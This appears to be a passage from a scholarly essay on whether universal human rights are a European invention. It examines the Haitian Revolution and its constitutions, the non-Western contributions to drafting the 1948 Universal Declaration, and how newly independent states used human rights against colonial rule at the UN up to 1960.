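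Michel-Rolph Trouillot, a Haitian anthropologist, argued in *Silencing the Past* (1995) that the revolution was "unthinkable" to Europeans even as it happened, because their philosophy had no place for slaves who could plan a revolution and found a state. If he is right, we would expect white observers to have attributed the uprising to outside agitators, and the rebels to have developed their aims during the fighting, since they could not have taken them from any existing theory.

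The political theorist Adom Getachew (2016), in *Universalism After the Post-colonial Turn*, objects to treating Haiti as the fulfilment of French ideals, because this credits Haitians only with completing someone else's project. She also thinks "exclusion" misdescribes colonial slavery. French slave law treated the enslaved as persons when it punished them and as property when they were sold, so they lived under its domination, not outside it. On her reading, Haitians developed their own universal, centred on autonomy, both for individuals who worked their own land and for a people free of foreign rule. If she is right, the earliest demands should concern the plantation, and Haitian constitutions should contain rules with no French model.

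### What the insurgents of 1791 wanted

The historian David Geggus explains in *Print Culture and the Haitian Revolution* (2007) why this is hard to establish. Most of the enslaved spoke Creole, which few people wrote, and more than half had been born in Africa. Their leaders dictated letters to free men of colour or white captives, who put them into French. White witnesses are unreliable because radicals tended to see a royalist plot in the rising and conservatives blamed radical ideas. Both looked for its cause among other whites, as Trouillot would predict.

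The rebels' reported demands varied. Some wanted freedom, land and the departure of the whites, while others asked for extra free days or an end to whipping. Some mentioned the rights of man, and many spoke of the king, who, according to a persistent rumour, had granted slaves three free days a week. One rebel passport carried the words "The iron rod is broken. Long live the king!"

Only two surviving documents from this period formally demand the complete end of slavery. In September 1791, the secretary of a leader named Jeannot dictated a proclamation telling the whites to take their jewels and leave, because the enslaved had earned the land with their sweat and blood. The other is a letter of July 1792, signed by the main leaders, Jean-François and Georges Biassou. Its author calls the colonists perjurers for keeping slaves after swearing to uphold the Declaration of the Rights of Man.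 Verso reprinted it as *To Live Free or Die* (2017), with an introduction that treats it as proof of an early turn to universal human rights. Geggus thinks it was probably a fraud. Its mixture of polished rhetoric and crude errors resembles nothing else from the rebel camp, and the royalist colonel who published it had a motive for fraud because he wanted to blame the revolt on radicals.

Without the letter, James's reading has little support for these years. In December 1791 Jean-François and Biassou had offered to help force their followers back to the plantations in return for better conditions and freedom for fifty leaders. Yves Benot, who published some of Biassou's correspondence in *Documents sur l’insurrection des esclaves de Saint-Domingue*, warns that we can't learn from the leaders' letters what the mass of fighters thought. The followers' reported demands about whipping, free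 days and land fit Getachew's reading better, although "autonomy" is her word for these demands.

African ideas probably mattered too, but it is hard to say how much. By tradition, the rising began with a religious ceremony at Bois Caïman in August 1791. The ceremony shows that religious practice could bring rebels together, but the accounts of what people said there come from later writers. John Thornton (1993), in *I Am the Subject of the King of Congo*, looked at politics in the Kingdom of Kongo, where many of the enslaved came from. Its civil wars involved arguments about the proper use of power, and Thornton suggested that captives from those wars brought the arguments with them. His title comes from Macaya, a rebel leader who declared himself the subject of three kings, those of Kongo, France and Spain.

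If Thornton is right, some of the insurgents may have had their own theory of what a just king owed his subjects, and their royalism need not have been a sign of backwardness or white manipulation. But in the later *Kongomania and the Numbers Game*, he doubts that Kongo's political ideas shaped Haiti's future and puts more weight on the kingdom's Christianity. Geggus has argued that scholars exaggerate the number of Kongolese in the colony, and Christina Mobley, in *Defenders of Liberty*, objects to judging their influence by their numbers.

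### Emancipation in 1793 and 1794

The language of rights became prominent in 1793, at first through a French official, Léger-Félicité Sonthonax. He had come to Saint-Domingue as a civil commissioner to enforce equality for free people of colour, and had publicly declared slavery necessary. By mid-1793 France was at war with Britain and Spain, and many of the rebels had joined the Spanish. On 20 June the colony's new governor attacked the commissioners in Cap Français, and the commissioners freed the enslaved men there who would fight for them. According to Island Luminous, an online history of Haiti, this limited offer failed to win over the rebels outside the city.

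On 29 August, Sonthonax freed everyone enslaved in the Northern Province. His proclamation, reproduced by the Digithèque de matériaux juridiques et politiques (2025), opens with the first article of the Declaration, which he calls the gospel of France. He ordered officials to post the whole Declaration in towns and army camps, abolished whipping, and suspended the Code Noir, the French slave code. Geggus notes that officials had decrees of this kind printed in Creole for reading aloud.

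The same proclamation kept field workers on their former masters' plantations. They had to sign on for a year for a share in a third of the revenue, and women received two-thirds of a man's share. Men without property who did not work or serve in the army faced prison. Sonthonax told the freed people that liberty was raising them from nothingness to existence, that they should prove themselves worthy of it, and that they would soon equal the nations of Europe. Decolonial critics object to this kind of test, but Sonthonax declared the people free before they had passed it, and then set conditions on how they could live.

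In February 1794 the Convention extended abolition to the rest of the French colonies. Its deputies applied the principle of 1789 to slavery only after the enslaved had made the old order unworkable. The vote also counts against a strong version of Trouillot's thesis, because French revolutionaries could evidently imagine Black citizens once events forced them to consider it. Diderot had predicted a Black liberator. Trouillot's narrower claim still holds, since almost nobody in France expected former slaves to lead an army and govern a country.

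### Toussaint Louverture's constitution

Toussaint Louverture, a freedman, had fought for Spain before he joined the French Republic, and by 1801 he controlled the whole island. He supposedly found his calling in a passage of the *Histoire des deux Indes* that predicted a liberator. Geggus, who traces this story to an interview Toussaint gave at the height of his power, finds it plausible but thinks the book probably did little to shape Toussaint's career.

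The assembly that wrote Toussaint Louverture's constitution consisted of seven white men and three of mixed descent. In Mitch Abidor's translation of the *Constitution of 1801*, Article 3 permanently bans slavery and declares that all men on the island "are born, live and die there free and French". This was bolder than the Declaration of 1789 because it explicitly prohibited slavery. The ban also came when France's own constitution, adopted in 1799, contained no declaration of rights, and it shows the kind of consistency James describes.

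The articles on labour are much less liberating. They describe the plantation as a family with the landowner as its father, and treat any worker's move to another home as ruinous to farming. Toussaint could issue police regulations to stop such moves. He also became governor for life and gained the power to censor publications. People could practise only Catholicism in public, a rule that fitted his hostility to Vodou, a religion enslaved people had built largely from African traditions.

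Toussaint needed export crops to pay for an army, and without an army the French might restore slavery. But many former slaves wanted plots of their own. In October 1801 plantation workers in the north rebelled, and Toussaint had his adopted nephew, General Moïse, shot for supporting them. James, who admired Toussaint, called the execution a crime. The Haitian sociologist Jean Casimir sees the revolution as a rejection of this whole order, and Rocío Zambrana (2021) draws on his work to argue that Haiti refused the project of modernity instead of completing it. The workers' resistance supports that reading, but the constitutions fit it badly, because they were meant to create a modern state with an army, courts and plantations.

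Napoleon Bonaparte, who then ruled France, told Toussaint that parts of the constitution offended the dignity and sovereignty of the French people, as Saylor Academy's *Haitian Constitution of 1801* (2011) records. He then sent an army under his brother-in-law, General Leclerc. Historians disagree about whether Napoleon already meant to restore slavery. His written instructions suggest he wanted only to remove Black officers from power, but Geggus thinks Leclerc's letters point, on balance, to an earlier spoken understanding that slavery would be restored. In May 1802 a French law upheld slavery in several colonies, and France soon re-established it in Guadeloupe. The French captured Toussaint and deported him to France, where he died in prison in April 1803. Jean-Jacques Dessalines, a former slave, defeated the remaining French forces that November.

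### Independence and the constitution of 1805

Dessalines proclaimed independence on 1 January 1804. He told Haitians that the "pitiful eloquence" of French proclamations had beaten them, but that French armies never had. He described the liberty France had offered as a phantom, said the French were not their brothers and never would be, and asked for vengeance. Between February and April his forces killed almost all of the several thousand French people who had stayed. No theory of universal rights can excuse those killings, whose victims included people who had not held slaves.

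The constitution of May 1805 rejects France but uses the vocabulary of its revolution. In the translation that Black Agenda Report's *DOCUMENT* (2024) reprints, the signatories speak before a Supreme Being in whose eyes all mankind are equal, and before a nature that has long treated them as outcast children. They abolish slavery for ever and end by commending to their successors a covenant of "the sacred rights of man", a phrase they kept even though they had sworn sixteen months earlier to renounce France for good. The constitution also ended the Catholic monopoly established under Toussaint and tolerated all worship, but Dessalines ruled as an emperor who appointed the judges and made the laws.

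Articles 12 to 14 are the best evidence for Getachew's argument. No white man could enter the country as a master or landowner, or acquire property there. The ban exempted naturalised white women, their children, and naturalised Germans and Poles, some of whom had sided with the revolution. All Haitians would from then on be "known only by the generic appellation of Blacks". Colonial officials had ranked people by minute differences of ancestry, with Black people at the bottom, and the new rule gave that group's name to every citizen.

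Buck-Morss sees this constitution as a retreat from the universalism of 1801 into racial nationalism. Getachew replies that a Pole could be Black under it, so the word stood for a political commitment against slavery and colonial rule. She also points to the 1816 constitution, which offered residence and eventual citizenship to Africans and Indians from elsewhere. Her interpretation explains the exemptions better than Buck-Morss's. But Article 12 still barred people by colour, whatever they had done, and admitted a few at the government's discretion.

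Siba Grovogui, whom Spector discusses, goes further than Getachew. He credits Haitians with a superior idea of rights based on bodily needs, and cites their protection of illegitimate children and abandoned women. The 1805 constitution is weak evidence for this, because its provision on children born outside marriage only promises a future law.

### The indemnity of 1825

France refused to recognise Haiti for two decades. In April 1825 King Charles X issued a decree offering independence on two conditions. The "present inhabitants" of Saint-Domingue would pay 150 million francs, in five yearly instalments, to compensate the former colonists, and French ships would pay only half the usual customs duties. He sent warships to deliver the decree, and President Jean-Pierre Boyer accepted. Haiti had paid 30 million by 1838, when France reduced the remainder to 60 million.

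Condorcet and Cugoano had both argued that slaveholders deserved no compensation, but Charles X made the freed people and their children pay it. The indemnity shows how little protection the principles of 1789 gave a Black state without powerful allies, and how easily a European government could put a planter's claim to property above a former slave's claim to liberty. It does not show what those principles require, because Charles X's government was a restored monarchy with little sympathy for them.

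### Why use does not prove authorship

Appeals to French principles in rebel documents show that those principles served the rebels' purposes, but they cannot show that the rebels learned to value freedom from France. The letter of July 1792 illustrates this even if it is a forgery. Its author argues that planters who have sworn to uphold the Declaration cannot keep slaves. The argument depends only on the planters' oath, so it would embarrass them whether the writer believed in the Declaration, merely found it useful, or had opposed slavery long before hearing of it. The constitution of 1805 is better evidence of conviction, since its signatories had already broken with France, though they also hoped to impress foreign "philanthropists".

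Enslaved people had resisted slavery in the Caribbean long before 1789, but resistance alone does not amount to a universal principle. Jean-François and Biassou, for example, bargained for their own freedom and offered to send their followers back to work. The principle that nobody may be a slave became law in Saint-Domingue between 1793 and 1801. French officials supplied much of the wording, but they applied it to slavery because of pressure from the insurgents, after the Declaration of 1789 had coexisted with the Code Noir for four years. The claim that Europeans alone created universal rights is therefore false, at least for the right against slavery.

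## Who wrote the Universal Declaration of Human Rights

The Universal Declaration dates from 10 December 1948, when the UN General Assembly approved it at a session in Paris. Its thirty articles cover civil liberties, such as free speech and a fair trial, and social rights, such as education and medical care. For decades most scholars treated it as a Western text. In *P.C. Chang and Charles Malik*, Roth (2023) recalls that these scholars named Eleanor Roosevelt of the United States, René Cassin of France, Geoffrey Wilson of Britain and John Humphrey of Canada as its main drafters. More recent historians have found in the minutes that delegates from Asia, the Middle East and Latin America proposed or fought for important phrases. Waltz (2001) drew attention to the delegates from small states in *Universalizing Human Rights*, and summarises her findings in openDemocracy's *How human rights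 went global*. If these historians are right, Walter Mignolo's claim that Europeans invented the "human" of human rights does not fit the Declaration, which is the best-known modern statement of those rights.

### From San Francisco to Cassin's draft

The great powers had not planned a declaration. Their draft of the UN Charter, negotiated at Dumbarton Oaks in 1944, mentioned human rights once. Glendon (2020) credits the twenty Latin American delegations, the largest bloc at the founding conference in San Francisco, with pressing for more. In 1938 the Inter-American Conference at Lima had already adopted a "Declaration in Defense of Human Rights". At San Francisco, Panama asked the delegates to adopt a finished declaration. Waltz attributes the text to a Chilean lawyer, Alvarez, while Gita Sahgal, in openDemocracy's *Who wrote the Universal Declaration of Human Rights?*, credits Ricardo Alfaro,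 a former president of Panama. The conference declined to adopt it, but gave human rights more prominence in the Charter and arranged for a Commission on Human Rights.

At its first regular session, in early 1947, the eighteen-member Commission gave the drafting to its three officers: Roosevelt, the Chinese philosopher and diplomat Peng Chun Chang, and the Lebanese philosopher Charles Malik. Hobbins's *Rene Cassin and the Daughter of Time* describes their one remembered meeting. Malik wanted to begin from Thomas Aquinas. Chang jokingly suggested that Humphrey, who directed the UN's Human Rights Division, should first spend six months in China studying Confucianism. Roosevelt felt out of her depth and poured the tea. They agreed only that Humphrey would write a draft.

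Humphrey finished the draft in about six weeks. He consulted proposals by the Cuban jurist Gustavo Gutiérrez, the novelist H. G. Wells, the international lawyer Hersch Lauterpacht and several organisations. One of his sources was the American Law Institute's *Statement of Essential Human Rights* (1945). The Institute presented it as the work of a committee "representing principal cultures of the world", but had chosen the committee itself. Humphrey's staff added a 408-page compilation of supporting documents, which drew on constitutions from around the world. Malik later said that, because of this breadth, no regional philosophy had prevailed. That is generous, since the individual proposals Hobbins lists came from Britain and the Americas.

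The Soviet Union objected to the procedure, so Roosevelt replaced the group of three with a committee of eight that included Soviet and French members. According to its report to the UN Commission on Human Rights, this committee also had a British draft and some American rewordings. In June 1947 it asked Cassin to turn Humphrey's articles into a single declaration, which he did over a weekend. Cassin later claimed to be the sole author of the first draft, but Hobbins compares the French texts and finds that some of his articles are nearly identical to Humphrey's. Cassin did write his own preamble, and he added the idea that human beings should regard one another as brothers, in which he said he was following the principles of 1789. Humphrey, a Canadian, and Cassin, a Frenchman, therefore wrote the Declaration's first complete drafts, and everyone else had to work by amending them.

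### Hansa Mehta and "all human beings"

Article 1 begins "All human beings are born free and equal in dignity and rights." Defenders of the Declaration usually credit the first three words to Hansa Mehta, a women's rights activist who represented India, but the minutes support a narrower claim.

When the Commission met in Geneva in December 1947, the English text referred to "all men" and to acting "like brothers". Mehta objected that both phrases might exclude women and were out of date. Roosevelt answered that people generally understood "men" to include everyone, and the Commission adopted the article unchanged. According to the UN Commission on Human Rights' *Summary record of 34th meeting* (1947), Mehta then asked for "human beings" or "persons". The Belgian delegate thought this would logically require "brothers and sisters" as well. The Commission settled for a note explaining that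 "men" meant all human beings.

The wording changed in 1948, after the Commission on the Status of Women took up the same complaint. Columbia University's *Article 1* credits the Commission and its Danish chair, Bodil Begtrup. Extracts from the minutes in National History Day's *The Gender Equality* show a different Belgian delegate, Lebeau, suggesting "all human beings" as a compromise. Cassin's French draft, as Hobbins quotes it, already had *êtres humains*, so the problem may have arisen in translation. Mehta lost when she raised the objection, and others later secured the change with a phrase she did not coin. As India's delegate, though, she had noticed that a supposedly universal text could be read as leaving out half of humanity, while an American delegate saw no problem with the wording.

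At the same meeting, Mehta asked the Commission to add "colour" to the prohibited grounds of discrimination. Cassin said the drafters had taken "race" to include colour. Malik disagreed, and Carlos Romulo of the Philippines supported Mehta. The final text lists race and colour separately.

### Chang and Malik on the human person

In June 1947 Chang told the drafting committee of the UN Commission on Human Rights that Article 1 should mention not only reason but also an idea he translated literally as "two-man-mindedness". He offered "sympathy" or "consciousness of his fellow men" as English equivalents. The idea was *ren*, a central Confucian virtue whose written character combines the signs for "person" and "two". The committee eventually chose "conscience", a poor translation because the English word mostly refers to judging one's own conduct, whereas Chang meant an awareness of other people.

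The addition is relevant to the decolonial objection that Europeans made reason a test of who counts as human. Article 1 still names two capacities, reason and conscience, that someone could use as tests. But its first sentence declares that all human beings are born free and equal, before the article mentions either capacity.

Chang also helped to keep references to God out of the text. In the autumn of 1948 Brazil proposed to add that human beings are created in God's image. Roth explains that Chang opposed such statements because he feared they would estrange people from the document. Brazil withdrew its amendment. The delegates also voted 26 to 4, with 9 abstentions, to delete the words "by nature", according to National History Day's *The Origin of Human Rights*. As a result, the Declaration does not explain where human dignity comes from. Roth compares Chang's approach to John Rawls's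 idea of an "overlapping consensus", in which people accept the same principles for different reasons.

The Soviet delegate, Alexei Pavlov, pressed for something similar in June 1948. A draft of the preamble made the UN's pledge depend on a common understanding of the *nature* of rights. Pavlov objected that the members had agreed on which rights to list without ever agreeing on their nature. The UN Commission on Human Rights' *Summary record of the 77th meeting* (1948) reports that Roosevelt proposed dropping the reference to the nature of rights. The final text omits it. The drafters therefore knew that they disagreed and chose to leave the matter open, rather than simply assuming that everybody shared a European philosophy of the human being. Sylvia Wynter's worry still applies, because the most powerful readers may supply their own idea of Man where the text gives none.

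Malik, an Orthodox Christian who believed in natural law, would have welcomed a firmer foundation. He had more success in protecting the individual from the state. Roth credits him with the right of parents to choose their children's education, and with the description of the family as society's "natural and fundamental group unit". His interest in education came partly from having studied in Germany under the Nazis. Malik, who was Lebanese, was the Commission's most determined advocate of the individualism that critics of the Declaration often attack as Western. He also proposed what became Article 28, which entitles everyone to a social and international order in which these rights can be fully realised. That article goes beyond individualism, since it makes the organisation of the world economy and relations between states a question of rights.

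### Social rights and Latin America

Sahgal argues that Latin American delegates promoted the social and economic rights commonly credited to the Soviet Union, which concentrated instead on racial discrimination, a convenient way to embarrass the United States. Hernán Santa Cruz of Chile was one of the strongest advocates of social rights on the drafting committee. According to Waltz, delegates from China, the Philippines, Britain, Australia and the Soviet Union worked with the Latin Americans to negotiate a list that included food, clothing, shelter, medical care and social security. Chang, who had China's famines in mind, insisted on naming such necessities.

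The American states had adopted their own declaration at Bogotá earlier in 1948. In October the Guatemalan delegate, García Bauer, urged the General Assembly's Third Committee to borrow from it, and noted that the Commission had already done so. In his speech, recorded in the UN Third Committee's *Ninety-third Meeting* (1948), he traced natural rights to the Stoics and the French Revolution, and social rights to socialist thought. He did not claim that Latin America's contribution was independent of Europe.

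Latin American authorship shows that the Declaration was more than a project of the United States, Britain and France, but it is weaker evidence that colonised people wrote it. Mignolo's point about the leaders of South American independence also applies, because people of European descent still dominated most of these governments and Indigenous peoples had no delegations of their own. Santa Cruz later wrote that the value of the person "did not originate in the decision of a worldly power", a claim Indigenous Chileans could have used against Chile.

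### The clause on territories under foreign rule

On 17 June 1948 the Commission debated Pavlov's proposal that the preamble name the populations of trust and non-self-governing territories, the UN's terms for most colonies. Wilson, for Britain, objected that singling them out looked like discrimination, since the text already covered everyone. The French delegate, Ordonneau, said that France's Declaration of 1793 had applied to all French territories. He feared that a special clause would imply that people in the colonies did not already have equal rights. Most of them did not. That afternoon the Filipino delegate remarked that a citizen of a colonial power was perhaps not in a position to know all the facts.

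Several delegates offered alternatives. Chang wanted to add "and peoples" after "all nations". Omar Loutfi of Egypt proposed a reference to the populations of member states and of "territories under their jurisdiction". The UN Commission on Human Rights' *Summary record of the 78th meeting* (1948) gives the results. The Soviet clause on the colonies failed by 6 votes to 5, with 3 abstentions. Loutfi's wording passed by 9 to 3, with 2 abstentions, and Chang's by 8 to none, with 5 abstentions. Both additions remain in the preamble with small changes. Article 2 also forbids any distinction based on the status of the territory a person belongs to, a provision that Sahgal traces to a Yugoslav proposal.

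These words gave people in Algeria or Kenya the same rights, on paper, as people in Paris or London. Loutfi's phrase also had a weakness, because it described colonial rule as a form of jurisdiction without any criticism of it. Pavlov complained that the Commission was evading the subject with vague general statements, and his complaint had some merit. Sahgal lists national self-determination among the additions of newly independent states, but no article of the Declaration grants it.

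### The Third Committee and the final vote

From late September to early December 1948, the Third Committee, on which every member state had a seat, went through the text article by article. Malik presided with a stopwatch. Delegates from forty states spoke in the opening debate, and the committee considered more than 150 amendments.

Waltz finds that small states did much of the detailed work. When someone suggested making allowances for cultural practices in the article on torture, the Filipino delegate argued that culture could not excuse torture. Poland's delegate wanted the article on slavery to cover human trafficking. To prevent child marriage, Shaista Ikramullah of Pakistan defended the words "full age" in the article on marriage against the Saudi delegate, who favoured "legal marriageable age". Muslim delegates also disagreed about the freedom to change one's religion. The Saudis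 objected to it, while Pakistan's foreign minister, Zafrullah Khan, quoted the Qur'an in its favour.

These disputes are evidence against describing the drafting as a contest between the West and everyone else. But Waltz's findings do not show that small states had equal influence. Their amendments mostly extended rights to more people or closed loopholes, and few changed the basic design of a list of rights held by individuals.

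The Assembly approved the Declaration by 48 votes to none. The eight abstentions came from the Soviet Union, five other communist states, Saudi Arabia and South Africa, whose government had just begun to build apartheid. Émile Saint-Lot of Haiti, who reported to the Assembly for the Third Committee, called the text "a kind of common denominator" of ideas from all over the world.

### The people without a seat

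The historian Roland Burke, writing for Rorotoko, points out that the Assembly claimed to speak for the world when much of Asia and Africa was still under European rule. Only four African states belonged to the UN in 1948: Egypt, Ethiopia, Liberia and South Africa, where a white minority governed. Egypt was the only African member of the Commission. Britain, France and Belgium could speak in these debates about the territories they ruled, but the inhabitants could not. A seat also did not guarantee representation, since Chang spoke for a Nationalist government that was losing a civil war and controlled only part of China.

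Other critics discount the non-Western delegates who did take part, because they had studied at Western universities. Chang wrote his doctorate at Columbia University, where the American pragmatist John Dewey taught him. Malik studied with Alfred North Whitehead at Harvard and Martin Heidegger in Freiburg. Roth replies that both men drew on several traditions and that Chang himself thought labels such as "Eastern" and "Western" hid more than they explained. Discounting Chang for his education also overlooks his work on the committee, where he was one of the most active anticolonialists and attacked the idea that colonised peoples were not mature enough for full human rights.

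Malik is harder to defend as a non-Western voice, since his natural-law philosophy owed so much to Aquinas. Chang had been active in Christian student groups in America and lost his faith there, so his wish to leave God out of the Declaration was not simply Confucian. These biographies undermine the idea of a purely Western text, but they are an equal problem for defenders who present each delegate as the spokesman of a civilisation.

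### The anthropologists' statement of 1947

In June 1947, about a week after Cassin handed in his draft, the executive board of the American Anthropological Association warned the Commission against writing Western values into the declaration. In its *Statement on Human Rights* (1947), which the anthropologist Melville Herskovits drafted, the board asked how a declaration could apply to all human beings without reflecting only the values of Western Europe and America.

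The board argued that people acquire their hopes and moral values from the society they grow up in, so respecting individuals requires respecting their cultures. It held that science had found no way to rank cultures by quality. It also held that values are relative to the culture they come from, so a declaration based on one culture's beliefs would apply less well to humanity as a whole. Finally, it accused Europeans of having used belief in absolute values to justify exploitation and the denial of self-rule.

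The inference about ranking is weak. If nobody can measure the quality of cultures, then nobody can show that one is superior, but it doesn't follow that every practice deserves respect. The board also proposed its own worldwide standard, that people are free only when they live as their society defines freedom. This assumes that a society has one definition. Ikramullah and the Saudi delegate both appealed to Islam but disagreed about a girl's right not to marry, and the board's principle provides no way to decide which of them speaks for her society.

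The board made a stronger argument when it said that individuals cannot be free unless the group they identify with is free. A colonised person might have every civil liberty in the Declaration and still live under a government that foreigners had chosen. The drafters never answered this objection. The board also predicted that a declaration along eighteenth-century lines would not convince Indonesians, Africans, Indians or Chinese. That proved too pessimistic, since new states later used the Declaration against colonial rule. The American Anthropological Association has since changed its position, and in a later declaration of its own it takes the Universal Declaration as a baseline.

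### Goodale on UNESCO's survey

Defenders of universal rights have sometimes answered the anthropologists with a 1947 survey by UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture. Julian Huxley, its first head, wanted to find the philosophical principles behind human rights, so his staff sent a questionnaire to thinkers and institutions around the world. UNESCO published thirty of the replies in 1949. Mary Ann Glendon's *A World Made New* revived interest in the project in 2001, and some scholars then cited the survey as proof that every culture already contained the principles of human rights.

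The anthropologist Mark Goodale checked the archives and described what happened in the UNESCO Courier's *Human Rights* (2018). UNESCO sent between 150 and 170 questionnaires and received about sixty replies. A committee of experts then wrote a report for the Commission on Human Rights, most of whose members had apparently not known about the survey. The Commission discussed the report in a closed session in December 1947 and voted 8 to 4, with one abstention, not to distribute it to member states or use it in drafting the Declaration.

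The replies did not agree either. The Indian writer Humayun Kabir thought that the days of separate civilisations with separate conceptions of rights were over. The British critic Herbert Read doubted that rights existed on a universal scale, and the Italian philosopher Benedetto Croce held that criticism had destroyed the theory of natural rights. Goodale's *Letters to the Contrary* prints 22 further replies from the archives and several refusals. Goodale also found that the anthropologists' statement began as Herskovits's answer to UNESCO. The 1949 book left out this statement, so readers who took the book as evidence of worldwide agreement did not see the best-known dissent.

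Goodale rightly concludes that the survey cannot show human rights to be universal. Even unanimous answers from sixty invited intellectuals would have been little evidence of what most people believed. But his findings do not weaken the evidence about Mehta, Chang and Loutfi, because the delegates worked without the survey.

### What non-Western authorship can answer

The minutes show that Europeans and North Americans did not write the Declaration alone, so the charge of origin is wrong in its simple form. Delegates from elsewhere changed the content as well as the style, and Western delegates sometimes resisted them. A more careful version of the charge still holds, because Humphrey and Cassin wrote the drafts that the delegates amended, and the form, a numbered list of individual rights, comes from the American and French declarations of the eighteenth century.

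Pointing to who wrote the Declaration is a weaker answer to the complaint about representation. In *Rereading the UDHR*, Hoover notes that people often treat the vote in Paris in December 1948 as a moment of consensus that gives human rights their authority. If their authority did rest on consensus, they would have none, because most colonised peoples were absent. But an argument against torture on its merits does not depend on who was present at the vote.

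Enforcement was the Declaration's other great weakness. Christopher Mayhew, the British delegate, told the UN Third Committee that the Declaration would carry moral authority but create no legal obligations. An early draft included a right to petition the authorities. Pavlov thought one part of this article would have required the UN to hear people's complaints against their own governments, and he opposed it as interference between a state and its nationals. On 17 June 1948, shortly before adopting Loutfi's clause, the UN Commission on Human Rights moved the article to the end of the draft, without a number, and the final Declaration omits it. People in the colonies therefore gained a full set of rights but no international body to complain to.

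## Human rights in the campaign against colonial rule, 1950 to 1966

Because the Universal Declaration created no legal duties, the United Nations began drafting a covenant on human rights, a treaty that would bind the states that ratified it. In 1950 governments with colonies asked for a "colonial clause", which would let them ratify the covenant for their home territory and decide later, territory by territory, whether to apply it overseas. Over the next sixteen years newly independent states used human rights to argue against colonial rule at the UN, and changed what "human rights" meant.

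### The colonial clause

The colonial powers already had a model in the European Convention on Human Rights, which its first members signed in November 1950 and which let them leave out their colonies. According to Burke, Duranti and Moses in *Human Rights, Empire, and After*, the convention's supporters included keen imperialists such as Winston Churchill, who thought it expressed Europe's Christian and humanist values.

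The UN General Assembly's *Third Committee 294th Meeting* (1950) records the debate on the clause on 26 October 1950. Lord Macdonald, for Britain, presented the clause as a matter of self-government. He said London normally consulted colonial governments before committing them to a treaty, and they would lose that choice without the clause. René Cassin, one of the Declaration's drafters, admitted that France did not need the clause for the covenant's first eighteen articles, which covered basic liberties, but he wanted it for later treaties on subjects such as the family, where Christian and Muslim practice differed. He feared that uniform rules would either lower everyone's standards to those of the least developed peoples or force changes on people who were not ready for them. Eleanor Roosevelt said the United States did not need the clause but would support it out of regard for other governments'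 constitutional difficulties. The Belgian delegate, whose argument appears in the United Nations' *Draft Convention Relating to the Status of Refugees* (1951), compared the Congo to ancient Belgium, whose tribes had taken centuries to become civilised after the Roman conquest.

Lakshmi Menon of India replied that Asians had often heard that they were not ripe for independence. She thought the colonies needed the covenant most, because violations were most frequent there. The Ethiopian delegate went through the eighteen articles and found that a colony could apply all of them. Yugoslavia's delegate observed that the covenant would give colonised people rights and impose nothing on them. Pakistan's delegate asked why, if the colonial powers could not speak for these people, nobody had proposed inviting their representatives to the UN. Syria's delegate offered to accept the clause if it would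 really give the colonies a voice. Cassin had just told the committee that Algeria came under the same system as France, and the Syrian delegate read out a letter in which Algerian politicians denounced police violence that April.

Macdonald's point about consultation would have been stronger if the people of the colonies had elected the governments that London consulted. In most of Britain's African colonies, very few people could vote.

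Britain, France and Belgium appealed to differences between peoples, and Australia quoted the UN Charter on "due respect for the culture of the peoples concerned". Former colonies insisted that the same rights held everywhere. Decolonial critics find a test of readiness hidden in human rights, but in this debate the colonial powers used that test to argue for withholding those rights. The debate therefore does not fit a simple account of universalism as a tool of empire.

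The clause's opponents also had mixed motives. Saudi Arabia's delegate spoke movingly of inalienable rights, although slavery remained legal in his country until 1962. Among Latin American countries, Chile and Mexico opposed the clause, but Brazil supported it, arguing that people must be educated for freedom, while demanding an immediate end to whipping in the colonies.

The Philippines and Syria drafted the resolution that defeated the colonial clause, and the Assembly adopted it on 4 December 1950. Its text, in the UN General Assembly's *Resolutions adopted on reports of the Third Committee*, called for an article applying the covenant equally to a ruling state and all its territories. The UN Commission on Human Rights included this as article 72 of its draft. Britain and France kept trying to restore an exemption, but Burke and colleagues find that no UN human rights treaty ever included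 one. In 1966, however, after a Ukrainian proposal called the article into question, a French delegate told the UN General Assembly's Third Committee that it should stay. The final covenants contain neither the article nor a colonial exemption.

### Self-determination becomes a human right

On the day it rejected the colonial clause, the UN General Assembly also voted 30 to 9, with 13 abstentions, to ask the Commission to study how to secure the right of peoples to self-determination. This is the right of a people to choose its own political status, and the Universal Declaration had not mentioned it.

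Thirteen states, including Afghanistan, Egypt, India, Indonesia and the Philippines, then proposed to write self-determination into the treaty. Western governments objected that it was a political principle, too vague for a legal text, and that it belonged to groups, whereas human rights belonged to individuals. When the Third Committee debated the proposal in Paris in January 1952, the Liberian delegate said that most African peoples were deprived of self-determination because European powers had divided up the continent. The UN General Assembly's *3rd Committee, 403rd meeting* (1952) records confusion over overlapping amendments. Roosevelt wanted to see the final text in writing before voting, but the Saudi delegate, Jamil Baroody, feared that opponents would use the delay to sabotage the proposal. The committee approved it by 33 votes to 9, with 10 abstentions. Australia, Belgium, Britain,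 Canada, France, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Turkey and the United States voted against.

The proposal answered the American Anthropological Association's 1947 objection that individuals cannot be free unless their group is free. But the Western objection had some merit. A right that belongs to a people needs somebody to exercise it, usually a government, and governments can invoke it against their own citizens. The resolution did not define a people. After independence, most new states denied the right to minorities that wanted to secede, as Nigeria did in its war against Biafra.

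### Bandung and the declaration of 1960

In April 1955, twenty-nine Asian and African governments met at Bandung in Indonesia. Burke's *Decolonization and the Evolution of International Human Rights* begins its history with this conference, which had human rights on its agenda from the start. The Chinese premier, Zhou Enlai, was the main opponent of endorsing the Universal Declaration, largely because his government had taken no part in drafting it and still had no seat at the UN. Charles Malik, for Lebanon, argued for endorsement. In the end the delegates gave full support to the human rights principles of the UN Charter and "took note" of the Declaration as a common standard for all peoples. They also called self-determination a precondition for the full enjoyment of every other right.

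Bandung had no legal force, but it brought together governments that were beginning to vote as a group. In 1960 seventeen new states joined the UN, all but one of them African. That September the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, proposed a declaration against colonialism. Forty-three Asian and African states wrote their own, less polemical version, which the General Assembly adopted on 14 December by 89 votes to 0. Australia, Belgium, Britain, the Dominican Republic, France, Portugal, South Africa, Spain and the United States abstained.

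The Declaration on the Granting of Independence to Colonial Countries and Peoples begins by calling foreign domination a denial of fundamental human rights. It adds in its third article that a lack of political, economic, social or educational preparation should never serve as a pretext for delaying independence. Ten years earlier, delegates from Britain, France and Brazil had relied on arguments about such a lack of preparation, but now no government was willing to vote for them. The declaration was not binding, and Portugal fought to keep its African colonies until 1974. But the Assembly soon set up a committee to press for the declaration to be applied, and colonial powers had to defend their rule there year after year.

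### The treaties of 1965 and 1966

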